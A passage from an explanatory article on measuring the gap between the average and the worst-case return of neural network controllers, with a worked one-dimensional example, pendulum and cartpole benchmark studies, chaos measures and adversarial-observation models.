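# Measuring the gap between average and worst-case performance of neural network controllers

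## Controllers, returns and regions

A neural network controller takes measurements from a system, such as a drone, a robot arm or a simulated pendulum, and computes the next command to its motors. Engineers often train these controllers by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network by trial and error, usually in a simulator, so that it collects more reward. They then test the network by running it many times from random starting points and averaging the scores. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) call this average the most commonly used measure of a controller's quality and warn that it may be misleading.

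Worst-case evaluation instead aims to find the lowest score the controller can get across a stated set of starting states and a stated set of disturbances. The gap is how far this score falls below the average. Measuring it is somewhat urgent because learned controllers increasingly run on real machines. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, argue that the complexity that makes learned robot controllers capable also makes them hard to trust, and that reward functions alone have not fixed this.

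### The closed loop

The state s is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as a pendulum's angle and angular speed. The action a is the command sent to the system, such as a torque. A controller is a function that turns an observed state into an action. The reinforcement learning literature calls it a policy and writes it as π. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, lecture notes on sequential decisions under uncertainty, Grand-Clément (2026) orders policies by what they may depend on. The most general policies use the whole history and a random draw. The simplest, called stationary deterministic policies, always take the same action in the same state. An ordinary feedforward network that outputs the action is a policy of this simplest kind.

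The system then moves to its next state. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, write the movement as

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, w_t),

where f stands for the physics and w_t for a disturbance, which may be an outside push, a modelling error, sensor noise or an actuator fault. Each action changes the next state, and the next state determines the next action, so controller and system together form a closed loop. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, calls this a neural feedback loop and puts noise in two separate places. One term corrupts the measurement before it enters the network, and another shifts the state itself. A sensor error therefore does harm only through the action it causes, whereas a gust of wind moves the drone whatever the network computes.

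A reward r is a number attached to each step. In the pendulum benchmark that Cyranka and colleagues study, the reward is −θ² − 0.1ω² − 0.001a², where θ is the angle from upright, ω the angular speed and a the torque. The reward is 0 when the pendulum is upright and still with the motor off, and negative otherwise. The return G is the sum of the rewards over one run, which lasts 200 steps in that benchmark. Much of the theory multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The starting distribution sets how likely each initial state is.

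### A controller small enough to compute by hand

Take a system whose state is a single number x, with next state

x' = 1.2x + u + w,

where u is the action and w the disturbance. With u and w both zero, x grows by 20% every step, rather as a pole balanced on its end falls faster the further it leans. The controller is u = −sat(0.7x). The function sat limits its argument to the interval from −1 to 1: it leaves 0.4 alone and turns 2.8 into 1. The controller thus pushes against the deviation, in proportion to it, until the motor reaches its limit.

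This controller is also a small neural network. Most networks in this field use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and applies ReLU to each entry, and the final layer leaves out the ReLU. Two such units are enough to build the limiter, since

sat(y) = ReLU(y + 1) − ReLU(y − 1) − 1.

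Everett mentions the same device, two ReLUs at the end of a network, as a simple way to include motor limits in the analysis. In the example, the hidden layer computes 0.7x + 1 and 0.7x − 1 and applies ReLU to get h₁ and h₂. The output layer then returns u = −h₁ + h₂ + 1. At x = 4, the hidden values are 3.8 and 1.8, so u = −3.8 + 1.8 + 1 = −1. At x = 1, they are 1.7 and −0.3, and ReLU sets the second to 0, so u = −1.7 + 0 + 1 = −0.7.

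Each ReLU is either off, with output zero, or on. As long as no unit switches, the network is a linear function of the state. Here the state line splits into three pieces. Both units are off for x below −10/7 (about −1.43), only the first is on between −10/7 and 10/7, and both are on above 10/7. Networks of practical size split their state space in the same way, but into far more pieces.

A run lasts 50 steps, from state x₀ to state x₄₉. Each step with |x| at most 10 earns a reward of 1, so the highest possible return is 50. The starting state x₀ is drawn uniformly from [−5.05, 5.05]. The disturbance w is 0 except where noted, and there it can take any value with |w| at most 0.05.

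A run from x = 4 goes like this:

| Step | State x | 0.7x | Action u | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.000 | 2.800 | −1.000 | 3.800 |
| 1 | 3.800 | 2.660 | −1.000 | 3.560 |
| 2 | 3.560 | 2.492 | −1.000 | 3.272 |
| 3 | 3.272 | 2.290 | −1.000 | 2.926 |
| 4 | 2.926 | 2.048 | −1.000 | 2.512 |
| 5 | 2.512 | 1.758 | −1.000 | 2.014 |
| 6 | 2.014 | 1.410 | −1.000 | 1.417 |
| 7 | 1.417 | 0.992 | −0.992 | 0.708 |
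| 8 | 0.708 | 0.496 | −0.496 | 0.354 |

From there the state halves at every step, and the run scores the full 50.

The table shows two regimes. Near the centre, for |x| up to 10/7, the limiter does nothing, so u = −0.7x and x' = 1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x. For larger positive x the motor pushes as hard as it can, u = −1, and x' = 1.2x − 1. Setting x' equal to x in this second formula gives 0.2x = 1, or x = 5, a state at which the push exactly cancels the growth. Subtracting 5 from both sides of the formula gives

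x' − 5 = 1.2(x − 5).

On either side of 5, the state's distance from 5 grows by a factor of 1.2 per step. A state that starts below 5 moves towards the centre, slowly at first, until it reaches the halving regime. A state that starts above 5 moves upwards and never returns. By symmetry, −5 is also a tipping point.

The failure is due to the motor. For any x above 5, even the strongest push available, u = −1, leaves the next state further out than the last, so no controller with this motor could recover. A stronger motor with limit c moves this threshold to 5c but does not remove it. This agrees with a theorem in *Saturated feedback stabilizability to trajectories for the Schlögl parabolic equation* (2021) that if a simple one-dimensional system is unstable when left alone, no bounded control, however large the bound, can bring it back exponentially fast from every start. *Ball on a beam*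 (2010) states that the starts from which a given limited controller recovers always lie inside the set from which some admissible control could recover. In the example, both sets are the open interval from −5 to 5.

### Average return, worst-case return and the gap

The average return is

J = E[G(s₀)],

the expected return when the start s₀ comes from the starting distribution. Evaluators estimate it by the mean over a finite number of test runs.

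For the worst case the evaluator first has to name two sets. The region R is a set of states, for example a box with limits on each coordinate, or a ball of given radius around one state. The disturbance set D contains the disturbances that the evaluation allows; in the running example it holds either the single sequence w = 0 throughout or all sequences whose entries stay within 0.05 of zero. The worst-case return is

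W(R, D) = inf G(s₀, w), over all s₀ in R and all w in D,

and the gap is J − W(R, D). For a fixed controller, the worst-case cumulative reward that Curcio and colleagues write as β is the same quantity, the largest number below which the return never falls across the stated starts and disturbances.

The abbreviation inf stands for infimum, the greatest lower bound. Unlike a minimum, it may not be the return of any run. In the running example, some run always attains it because returns are whole numbers from 0 to 50. Grand-Clément proves the corresponding result for systems with finitely many states and actions and uncertain transition probabilities. If the set of possible probabilities is compact (closed and bounded), some member of it attains the worst case.

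Enlarging the region R or the disturbance set D can only lower W or leave it unchanged, so a gap reported without R and D is close to meaningless. The gap can even be negative, because it compares an average over one set of starts with a minimum over another, and the evaluator chooses both sets. In the example, every undisturbed run from the region [−1, 1] scores 50, while J is slightly below 50 because it includes some starts beyond the tipping point. Other measures of the shortfall include regret, which compares the controller with the best achievable one.

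### Which chance to average and which to minimise

Many systems contain chance of their own, and some controllers pick actions at random. The return then varies even when start and disturbance are fixed. The usual convention puts the expectation inside the infimum:

W(R, D) = inf E[G | s₀, d], over all s₀ in R and all d in D.

The evaluator averages the return over random quantities whose distribution is known and takes the minimum over quantities for which only the limits are known. *ORVIT* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning with uncertain models, defines the robust value of a policy at a given state as the infimum, over all system models in a stated set, of the expected sum of rewards from that state.

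Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, apply the convention to sensor errors and work through an example of two steps. The state starts at 1, and the next state is s + a + e, where e is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward is s + a, and the policy copies the observed state, a = s. An imaginary adversary may shift each observation by up to 0.5. Call the shifts ε₀ and ε₁. The first reward is 2 + ε₀, the second state is 2 + ε₀ + e, and the total comes to

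6 + 3ε₀ + ε₁ + 2e.

The last term averages to zero, so the expected return with no adversary is 6. The worst shifts, −0.5 both times, lower it to 4, so the gap is 2. The first shift lowers the return three times as much as the second because it also affects the next state. If the evaluator also minimised over e, the worst case would be minus infinity, since Gaussian noise has no lower limit. Letting the adversary see the noise before choosing the shifts is a milder change, which can lower the worst-case expected return but never raise it.

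Yang and colleagues also average over the starting state. Their robustness condition requires that no allowed adversary reduce the expected return by Δ or more, but a small region of starting states with very low returns barely changes the expected return. W(R, D) minimises over starting states, so the same region determines its value.

In an example from Grand-Clément, two policies have equal averages but different worst cases. From a home state, action 1 leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise; action 2 swaps these probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back home. Suppose p is either 0 or 1, but unknown. A policy that always takes action 1 gets the maximum return if p is 1 and nothing if p is 0. A policy that chooses between the actions with a fair coin at each visit gets half the maximum in expectation for either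 value of p. If both values are equally likely, the two policies have the same average, but the worst case is zero for the first and half the maximum for the second.

W can be hard to compute, even for a fixed policy. Grand-Clément shows that deciding whether the worst-case return falls to a given level can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every instance. The proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, uses a system with no actions to choose. One state gives a reward of 1, and the adversary picks transition probabilities that allow moves only along the edges of a graph, aiming to return to that state as rarely as possible. The adversary can achieve the lowest conceivable return exactly when the graph contains a closed route that visits every vertex once, and deciding whether such a route exists is a classic hard problem.

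### Two meanings of local robustness

Researchers use "local robustness" for two different properties. The first, output robustness, concerns the network alone and means that its action changes little, or keeps a required form, across a region of inputs. The second concerns the closed loop and means that the return of the whole run stays high across a region of starting states and under the allowed disturbances.

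*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines two certificates for controllers that choose from a finite list of actions. The first is the largest radius within which no observation error changes the action chosen in a given state. The second is a lower bound on the return when observation errors up to a given size occur at every step of the run.

In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) make the same distinction between step-wise and multi-step verification. Their step-wise example is a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. The evaluator takes all sensor readings within a small box around the true one and checks that none of them makes the network choose "forward". This check doesn't involve the robot's motion, so general tools for neural networks can do it. Multi-step verification checks whether any run from a set of starting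 states ends in a collision, which also requires a model of the system. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be locally robust at every step and still become unsafe over a long run, as small errors compound.

In the running example, either property can hold without the other, even with no errors. The network's output is exactly −1 across the region [4.95, 5.05], so it is as stable as possible, and −1 is the right action, a full push towards the centre. But a run from 4.95 scores 50, while a run from 5.05 passes 10 at step 26 and scores 26. On [−1, 1], the action swings from 0.7 to −0.7, which is 70% of the motor's full range, yet every run scores 50.

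## How a high average return can hide failing regions

### The running example in numbers

With no disturbance, the running example's controller fails from every start beyond the tipping points at −5 and 5. Starts are drawn uniformly from [−5.05, 5.05], which has length 10.1. The failing pieces at the two ends have a combined length of 0.1, so the share of starts that fail is 0.1/10.1, or 1 in 101.

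The lowest return, 26, comes from the two ends of the interval. Failing starts nearer a tipping point last longer, and the mean over all of them is about 31.2. The average return is then

J = (100/101) × 50 + (1/101) × 31.2 ≈ 49.81.

The worst-case return is 26 and the gap is 23.8.

A set of 100 random runs misses every failing start with probability (100/101)^100, about 37%. If one of the 100 runs fails, it lowers the mean by at most 0.24, so the mean still looks excellent. The worst return, 26, comes only from starts within about 0.006 of either end of the interval. These are roughly 1 in 800 starts, and 100 random runs miss all of them 88% of the time. Starts less than 0.0007 beyond a tipping point still score the full 50, because the run ends before the state passes 10.

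The average limits how common bad returns can be. No run scores above 50, so with J = 49.81, at most 0.19/24 of the runs, or 0.8%, can score 26 or less. But we can't tell from this limit whether those runs start close together, or how low an even rarer run might score.

### Low-return runs on two benchmark tasks

In 2023, Cyranka and colleagues looked for such failures in two standard tasks. In the pendulum task, the angular acceleration is 3a + 15 sin θ, where the torque a is limited to between −2 and 2. The motor can contribute at most 6 to the acceleration, while gravity can contribute up to 15, so the controller has to swing the pendulum back and forth to get it upright.

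They trained a deep network with TD3, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. They then fitted simpler controllers to its behaviour and tuned them for return: a network with one hidden layer of 10 neurons and several short formulas. They also tested a formula that Landajuela and coauthors had published in 2021,

a = −7.08 sin θ − (13.39 sin θ + 3.12ω)/cos θ + 0.27.

The averages below, with their standard deviations, come from 100 runs of 200 steps. The lowest returns come from a separate search over runs of 1,000 steps.

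| Pendulum controller | Average, training simulator | Average, explicit Euler | Lowest found, training simulator | Lowest found, explicit Euler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 ± 86 | −138 ± 77 | −426.4 | −401.4 |
| Published formula | −150 ± 87 | −703 ± 445 | −873.8 | −5,391.1 |
| Network with 10 neurons | −157 ± 99 | −304 ± 308 | −926.8 | −747.3 |
| Fitted formula (two tunings) | −165 ± 113 and −207 ± 183 | −659 ± 461 and −604 ± 490 | −9,869.6 | none given |

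In the training simulator, the deep network and the published formula have nearly the same average return and spread, but their returns differ widely when the numerical integration scheme changes. The training simulator advances the pendulum in steps of 0.05 seconds using semi-implicit Euler, which updates the speed first and then uses the new speed to update the angle. Explicit Euler uses the old speed to update the angle. Both schemes approximate the same physics, but switching to explicit Euler lowers the formula's average return to −703, while the network's stays at −138.

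The formula loses so much because in some runs the pendulum never settles. Under explicit Euler, Cyranka and colleagues proved the existence of a cycle of 28 steps in which the pendulum goes round once and comes back to the same state, so that it can spin forever. Every step of this cycle costs at least 0.64. They proved similar cycles under both schemes for time steps from 0.01 down to 0.001 seconds. Smaller steps follow the true motion more closely, and at the smallest step the two schemes nearly agree on how long a turn takes, 1.84 and 1.87 seconds. This suggests that a real pendulum under this formula could spin as well, and that the coarse training simulator is the exception. There, all 100 simulated runs settled upright. (A smaller time step also lets the controller act more often, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

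To find the lowest returns they used CMA-ES, an evolutionary search. It tries a batch of starting states, keeps those with the lowest returns and draws the next batch around them. Even in the training simulator, the lowest return found for the published formula is about twice as bad as the network's, −874 against −426. (Controllers with equal rewards can also break a stated safety rule on very different shares of a region.)

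The different run lengths affect the comparison between these figures and the averages. Pendulum rewards are never positive, so cutting a run from 1,000 to 200 steps can only raise its return or leave it unchanged. The effect is probably small for the deep network, because the search found no especially long failures and the reward is close to zero while the pendulum is upright. The effect is large for the spinning formula, whose return of −5,391 averages about −5.4 per step. At that rate, its return over 200 steps would be about −1,080.

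### Proving that the bad runs exist

A bad simulated run could be an artefact of rounding, so Cyranka and colleagues backed the pendulum runs with computer-assisted proofs. These use interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with an interval certain to contain the true value. Simulating from a tiny interval around the starting state then gives an interval certain to contain the return. The intervals widen as the run goes on, so one pendulum run of 1,000 steps needed numbers with 163 binary digits, compared with 53 in ordinary double precision.

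No finite simulation can show that a run repeats forever, so the cycles need a different proof. Cyranka and colleagues write all the states of a supposed cycle as one long vector X. They define a function G(X) that is zero exactly when each state leads to the next and the last leads back to the first, give or take whole turns. From an approximate cycle X̄, found numerically, they take a Newton-like step,

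T(X) = X − A G(X),

where the matrix A approximates the inverse of G's derivative at X̄. Let Y be a bound on the size of A G(X̄), the distance that this step moves X̄. Let Z be a bound on the factor by which T changes distances between points within a radius r* of X̄. If Z is below 1 and Y/(1 − Z) is at most r*, then repeated steps close in on a single point where G is zero. That point is a true cycle. The computer checks both conditions in interval arithmetic.

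A proof of this kind gives an upper bound on the worst-case return. That return can't be higher than the return of a run that exists, but it may be much lower.

In the other task, cartpole swing-up, the controller moves a cart along a track to swing up a pole hanging from it. The reward is cos θ per step, and a run lasts 500 steps unless the cart leaves the track. The deep network averaged 382.9 with a standard deviation of only 9 in its training simulator, and 381.2 under the other integration scheme. A fitted formula's average fell from 334.3 to 220.2 under the same change.

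In their search on this task, Cyranka and colleagues let runs continue for 2,000 steps even after the cart left the track, and they subtracted half the squared speeds of cart and pole from the reward. With the time step halved, the deep network averaged 760.9 with a standard deviation of 18.4, yet the search found a start that scored −396,075. The cosine term can account for at most 2,000 of this, so nearly all of it comes from the speed penalty. The score shows how violently control breaks down, but it isn't comparable to the average, because the ordinary task ends a run when the cart leaves the track. At the original time step, the search found nothing similar for this network.

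They also proved that the deep network has cycles on the cartpole, but these are harmless wobbles that tilt the pole by at most 3.5 degrees. They could not prove returns for its other runs, because a network with layers of 400 and 300 units widens the intervals too fast. They conjecture that controllers with more parameters are more robust, but the evidence is weak because it includes only one deep network per task.

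### A start of near-zero probability

The lowest pendulum return, −9,869.6, equals −1,000π² to the precision given. The reward is −π² per step when the pendulum hangs straight down, motionless and with the motor off. The fitted formula has no constant term, so its output in that state is zero and the pendulum hangs there for the whole run. The published formula adds 0.27 to its output, which is enough to start the pendulum moving.

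A start drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of landing exactly on this hanging state, and the pendulum escapes from nearby states. Cyranka and colleagues list two starts for the fitted formula that match the hanging state to five decimals in angle and speed. From these starts, the pendulum was upright after about 200 steps, with returns of −1,339 and −1,409. The escape time grows only logarithmically as the start gets closer to hanging, so a start would have to be extremely close for the return to drop by several thousand more.

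By definition, an isolated failing start such as the pendulum's hanging state counts toward the worst-case return if the region contains it. A little random noise in the system would remove the problem, because the expected return from the hanging state would then be close to that of neighbouring states, though an adversary who controls the disturbance could still hold the pendulum there. An evaluator can also report how much of the region scores below a given level, which distinguishes an isolated failing point from a larger failing region.

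A search for low returns can miss much lower ones, as the same state shows. With the time step halved, the formula still outputs zero at the hanging state, so the return over 1,000 steps is again −9,869.6. The lowest return that Cyranka and colleagues list for the fitted formulas of this form in that simulator is −2,812.4.

Other low returns are shared by nearby starts. For another fitted formula, the list includes a start at θ = −2.73, about 24 degrees from hanging, with a return of −7,483.6. A start 0.006 radians away, with almost the same speed, scored −7,483.0. The equation of motion may explain these returns. At full torque, a = 2, the acceleration 3a + 15 sin θ is zero where sin θ = −0.4, at θ = −2.73. The formula's output there exceeds the motor's limit, so the motor applies full torque, gravity cancels it, and the pendulum hovers. This resembles the tipping point of the running example,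 where the limited push also just balances the growth. An evaluator might reasonably set aside the motionless start as a curiosity, but would have less reason to set aside this one, because a nearby start scores almost the same.

### Neighbouring states with very different runs

In the running example a single point, 5, separates good positive starts from bad ones. Some trained controllers have no such tidy boundary. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how fast two runs from almost identical states drift apart. Their measure is the maximal Lyapunov exponent,

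λ = lim (1/t) ln(|s_t − ŝ_t| / |s₀ − ŝ₀|),

where s and ŝ are the two runs, the initial separation goes to zero and t goes to infinity. When λ is negative, the runs converge. When it is positive, small differences grow exponentially. If the states nevertheless stay within a bounded set, the system is chaotic.

Near the centre of the running example, the separation halves at every step, so λ = ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. Beyond the tipping point, λ = ln 1.2 ≈ 0.18, but the state diverges, so the example is unstable and not chaotic.

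Young and Pugeault trained controllers with three algorithms (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3) on seven simulated tasks. All three clearly beat a controller that does nothing. On the four tasks with two-legged walkers and a running "cheetah", every algorithm produced chaotic motion. On the three simpler tasks (moving a point mass, balancing a pole and swinging up a pole), SAC and TD3 had negative Lyapunov exponents and Dreamer V3 had slightly positive ones.

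For Dreamer V3 on the walking task, the Lyapunov exponent λ averaged 0.161. If this is a rate per step, an error grows by a factor of about 1.17 each step, and an error of 0.0001 reaches size 1 in about 57 steps. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) calls 1/λ the Lyapunov time, here about 6 steps, and treats it as the limit beyond which predictions of the state are no longer meaningful.

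Chaotic motion does not always lower the return. On the simple tasks, the rewards of neighbouring runs converged even under Dreamer V3, because the motion, though chaotic, stayed in a region where rewards are high. On the walkers and the cheetah, the rewards diverged along with the motion. In one demonstration with SAC, Young and Pugeault changed the walker's initial torso angle by up to 0.0005 degrees. The runs separated after about 50 steps and their total rewards differed considerably, although the controller did well on average.

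This undermines any test that samples starting states on a grid and assumes that the states in between behave alike. However, the exponents don't locate a worst case, because they are averages over 20 starting states per trained controller and measure how fast runs separate rather than how low the return goes.

Young and Pugeault also tried to reduce the chaos by adding a training penalty on the spread of Dreamer V3's predicted futures. The exponent fell from 0.169 to 0.065 for standing and from 0.161 to 0.141 for walking, with little change in reward. It rose for the cartpole swing-up, and only the point mass ended with a negative exponent. With random sensor noise, the penalised version did better on four of six tasks and about equally well on the other two, but this comparison again used average rewards.

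Later work has extended the idea. *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification* (2025) cites the study alongside research on finite-time Lyapunov exponents in fluid flows. The 2026 paper on chaotic systems proposes learning the whole distribution of returns, because methods that learn only the expected return often perform poorly on such systems.

Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, examined small changes to the network's parameters instead of the state. They applied single training updates to a controller, each based on a different batch of data, and measured the return after each. For a simulated walker trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, these returns had a standard deviation of 799. Penalising heavy-tailed return predictions during training cut this to 196. On another task, HalfCheetah, the same penalty raised the standard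 deviation from 265 to 413. If one update can change the return this much, a worst-case result for one version of a network does not necessarily hold for the next.

### Why safety arguments look at the worst case

A high average return can mislead when a bad run can end the series, because no good runs follow to make up for it. Suppose every start beyond the tipping point in the running example destroys the machine. An operator who plans 1,000 runs at an average return of 49.8 expects a total of about 49,800. But the machine lasts 101 runs on average, so the expected total is about 5,000.

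A small risk of failure per run becomes a large risk over many runs. If each run independently has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 100 runs is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. In the running example, a tester who makes 100 runs therefore has a 37% chance of seeing no failure. Even then, a customer who makes another 100 runs has a 63% chance of seeing at least one. A fleet of 100 machines has the same chance of at least one failure if each machine makes one run.

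A controller can also encounter a different mix of states in deployment than in testing. If starts in the running example came uniformly from [4.95, 5.05] instead of the whole interval, half of them would fail and the average return would drop from 49.8 to about 40.6, while the worst-case return would still be 26. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) gives the example of an operator of a private datacentre network who tests Sage, a learned controller of data traffic, on representative records of her own traffic. The averages are encouraging, but they don't rule out severe failures in production.

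An opponent may choose the system's state instead of drawing it from the starting distribution, so a bad state's low probability under that distribution gives no protection. Cyranka and colleagues argue that someone who knows a controller's bad runs and has access to the simulation setup could steer the system into them, and that on hardware this might damage the machine. Young and Pugeault describe an attacker who keeps nudging a chaotic system towards the path with the lowest reward.

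### The case for averages

Young and Pugeault write that in real-world control the worst case often matters more than the average. However, when runs repeat many times and a bad run does no harm beyond its own lost reward, the average is the right quantity because it predicts the total. In the running example, the return has a standard deviation of about 1.9 per run, so the total over 10,000 independent runs is about 498,100, give or take 400. If only lost reward matters, there is little reason to care that a few dozen of those runs scored below 30.

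Ranking controllers by worst case alone can be misleading. A controller that scored 27 from every start would rank above the running example, whose worst score is 26, despite earning only slightly more than half as much reward on nearly every run. The worst case may also come from a state like the motionless pendulum, which no real machine will occupy exactly, or from starts where no controller could succeed.

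Protecting against rare states can also make normal performance worse. In the Sage example, training the controller to send more aggressively when the network loses data changes its behaviour in good conditions too, because the same weights determine its behaviour in both cases. The operator then has to choose between normal performance and robustness, and normal performance may well matter more if the bad conditions are rare and the damage is recoverable.

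An average can also account for irreversible harm if the reward includes a penalty for it. In the running example, subtracting 100,000 points for a wrecked machine lowers the controller's true average from 49.8 to about −940, a clearly bad score. This works when someone can assign a number to the harm and the average is exact. But evaluators can only estimate the average, and 37% of evaluations that use 100 random runs would miss the failures and still report 50.

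## Choosing the region, the disturbance and the measure

Before testing a controller, an evaluator has to choose which states to examine, which disturbances to allow and which measure to report. The same controller can look faultless or poor depending on these choices.

### Regions of states

In the running example, a box of starting states is just an interval. With no disturbance, the worst-case return depends on its width as follows:

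| Region of starts | Worst-case return |
|---|---|
| [−5, 5] | 50 |
| [−5.01, 5.01] | 35 |
| [−5.05, 5.05] | 26 |
| [−5.5, 5.5] | 13 |
| [−6, 6] | 9 |

A test confined to [−5, 5] reveals no problem, but widening the interval by 0.01 at each end lowers the score by 15 points. The limits should therefore be based on what is known about where the machine can start.

An evaluator can instead focus on the states the controller reaches by recording those visited in ordinary runs and examining a ball around each. In the example, the run from x = 4 only moves inwards, so balls of radius 0.9 around its states contain no failing start. At radius 1.05, the ball around x = 4 extends to 5.05, and the worst-case return drops to 26.

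The region that a given radius covers also depends on how the evaluator measures distance, so two evaluations with the same radius may cover very different regions. Angles and speeds have different units, so they need scaling before one radius can apply to both. If distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, the ball is a box. If it means ordinary straight-line distance, the ball is round, and in ten dimensions it fills only 0.25% of the smallest box that encloses it.

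Distance can also be the number of changes made to the starting state. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, studied Overcooked, a simulated kitchen in which one policy controls two cooks. Their region contains the starting states within three changes of the standard kitchen, where each change puts an onion or a dish on an empty counter, or onions in an empty pot. All of these states could arise in normal play, which isn't true of an arbitrary ball in input space.

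The evaluator can also divide a large region into a grid and examine each cell. With m intervals per coordinate and n coordinates, the grid has mⁿ cells, and halving the cell width multiplies their number by 2ⁿ. At 100 intervals per coordinate, the pendulum, with two coordinates (angle and speed), needs 10,000 cells. The cartpole, with four (position and speed of the cart, angle and angular speed of the pole), needs 100 million. Sage, the data-traffic controller, takes 69 numbers as input. Even two intervals for each would give about 5.9 × 10²⁰ cells, and running the controller once per cell would take about 19 million years at a million runs per second.

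Even when a grid is small enough to test every cell, testing only one start per cell can miss failures. Suppose we divide [−5.05, 5.05] into 101 cells of width 0.1 and test their centres, −5.0, −4.9, …, 5.0. All 101 runs score 50, although half of each end cell lies beyond a tipping point. To rule out failures, the evaluator needs a method that covers every start in each cell.

### Kinds of disturbance

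*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than sixty test tasks, sorts disturbances by whether they change what the controller observes, the action that reaches the machine, or the environment itself. Changes to the environment include outside forces such as wind and changes to physical parameters, such as lengthening a simulated robot's torso from 0.3 to 0.5. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds delays and changes in the meaning of a scene, such as a moved goal. Both benchmarks also allow disturbed rewards, which matter during training but don't change how a finished controller behaves unless it takes the reward as an input.

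The evaluator must also state whether the disturbance is random or chosen by an adversary, and how often it can change. An adversary that can change a sensor's error at every step can also keep it fixed, so the worst-case return is the same as or lower than it would be if the adversary had to choose one error for the whole run.

Here is how several disturbances affect the running example. The third column gives the worst-case return of a run from x = 4.9.

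| Disturbance | Tipping point | Return from 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 50 |
| Sensor error of up to 3.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Outside push w of up to 0.05 | 4.75 | 20 |
| Motor delivers 90% of each command | 4.5 | 15 |
| Commands arrive one step late | 4.17 | 11 |
| Growth factor 1.25 instead of 1.2 | 4 | 9 |

The sensor error does no harm to the return, although it is 70 times as large as the push. At x = 5 the sensor may read as low as 1.5, but that still calls for a full push. Closer in, the errors can hold the state as far out as 4.9 but can't move it past 5. A constant push of 0.05, on the other hand, uses up some of the motor's limited force. It moves the tipping point to the state where 0.2x = 0.95, which is 4.75. (The push has this effect because it acts in the same direction at every step.)

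An evaluator can also treat the environment's whole history as a single disturbance. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* defines a scenario as a sequence

e = (c₀, c₁, …, c_{T−1}),

where c_t lists the network's conditions at step t, such as bandwidth, loss and delay. The operator limits the set of scenarios to realistic ones, for example by capping packet loss at 0.01% or restricting how fast capacity can change.

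Limits of this kind keep related quantities consistent. If the evaluator instead alters each of Sage's 69 inputs separately, the inputs may combine full link use with massive packet loss on an uncongested link, which no real queue can produce. A failure on such inputs is weak evidence of how Sage handles ordinary traffic, but it may still matter if a sensor can break or an attacker can forge the readings.

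### When the controller sees a false state

A car that plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position may drive into a wall. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state-adversarial version adds, for each state s, a set B(s) of states that an adversary may show the controller instead of s.

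When the true state is s, the adversary picks a false state ŝ from B(s) and the controller chooses its action from ŝ. The system then moves on from the true state s under that action. For a fixed controller π, the worst-case value V(s), which is the expected discounted return from s under the strongest adversary, satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a|ŝ) Σ_{s'} p(s'|s, a) [R(s, a, s') + γV(s')].

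Here π(a|ŝ) is the probability that the controller takes action a when it observes ŝ, p is the probability of the next state s', and R is the reward. The false state ŝ appears only inside π. Zhang and colleagues prove that if we start from any guess for V and repeatedly apply the right-hand side, the values converge to the true worst case. A computer can do this directly when there are few states.

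They also give an example with three states in which the usual ranking of policies reverses. Without an adversary, the best policy takes action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in states 2 and 3. An adversary shows it state 2 when it is in state 1, and state 1 when it is in state 2 or 3. Every action is then wrong, and the policy earns nothing. A policy that acts at random ignores what it sees, so the adversary can't affect it and it still earns some reward.

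In a robust Markov decision process, by contrast, the controller sees the true state and the adversary picks the transition probabilities, which suits a change in mass or length. Both lines of work are called "robust reinforcement learning", and *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns readers not to confuse them. In the table above, the sensor error belongs to the state-adversarial model and the changed growth factor belongs to the robust Markov decision process.

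Zhang and colleagues also bound how much return a false observation can cost. Let D be the largest total variation distance between the controller's action probabilities at a state s and at any ŝ in B(s). This distance is the most by which the two distributions can differ in the probability of any set of actions. The loss of value is then at most αD, with

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] R_max,

where R_max is the largest absolute reward. The bound is loose. For γ = 0.99, α is 19,802 R_max, but no two discounted returns can differ by more than 200 R_max. The bound is therefore informative only when D is below about 0.01. A deterministic controller has D = 1 as soon as any false state changes its action at all, so for such controllers the bound has little use as a measurement. Zhang and colleagues mainly use it to justify a training penalty that keeps the action similar across B(s).

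### Robustness to one disturbance may not carry over

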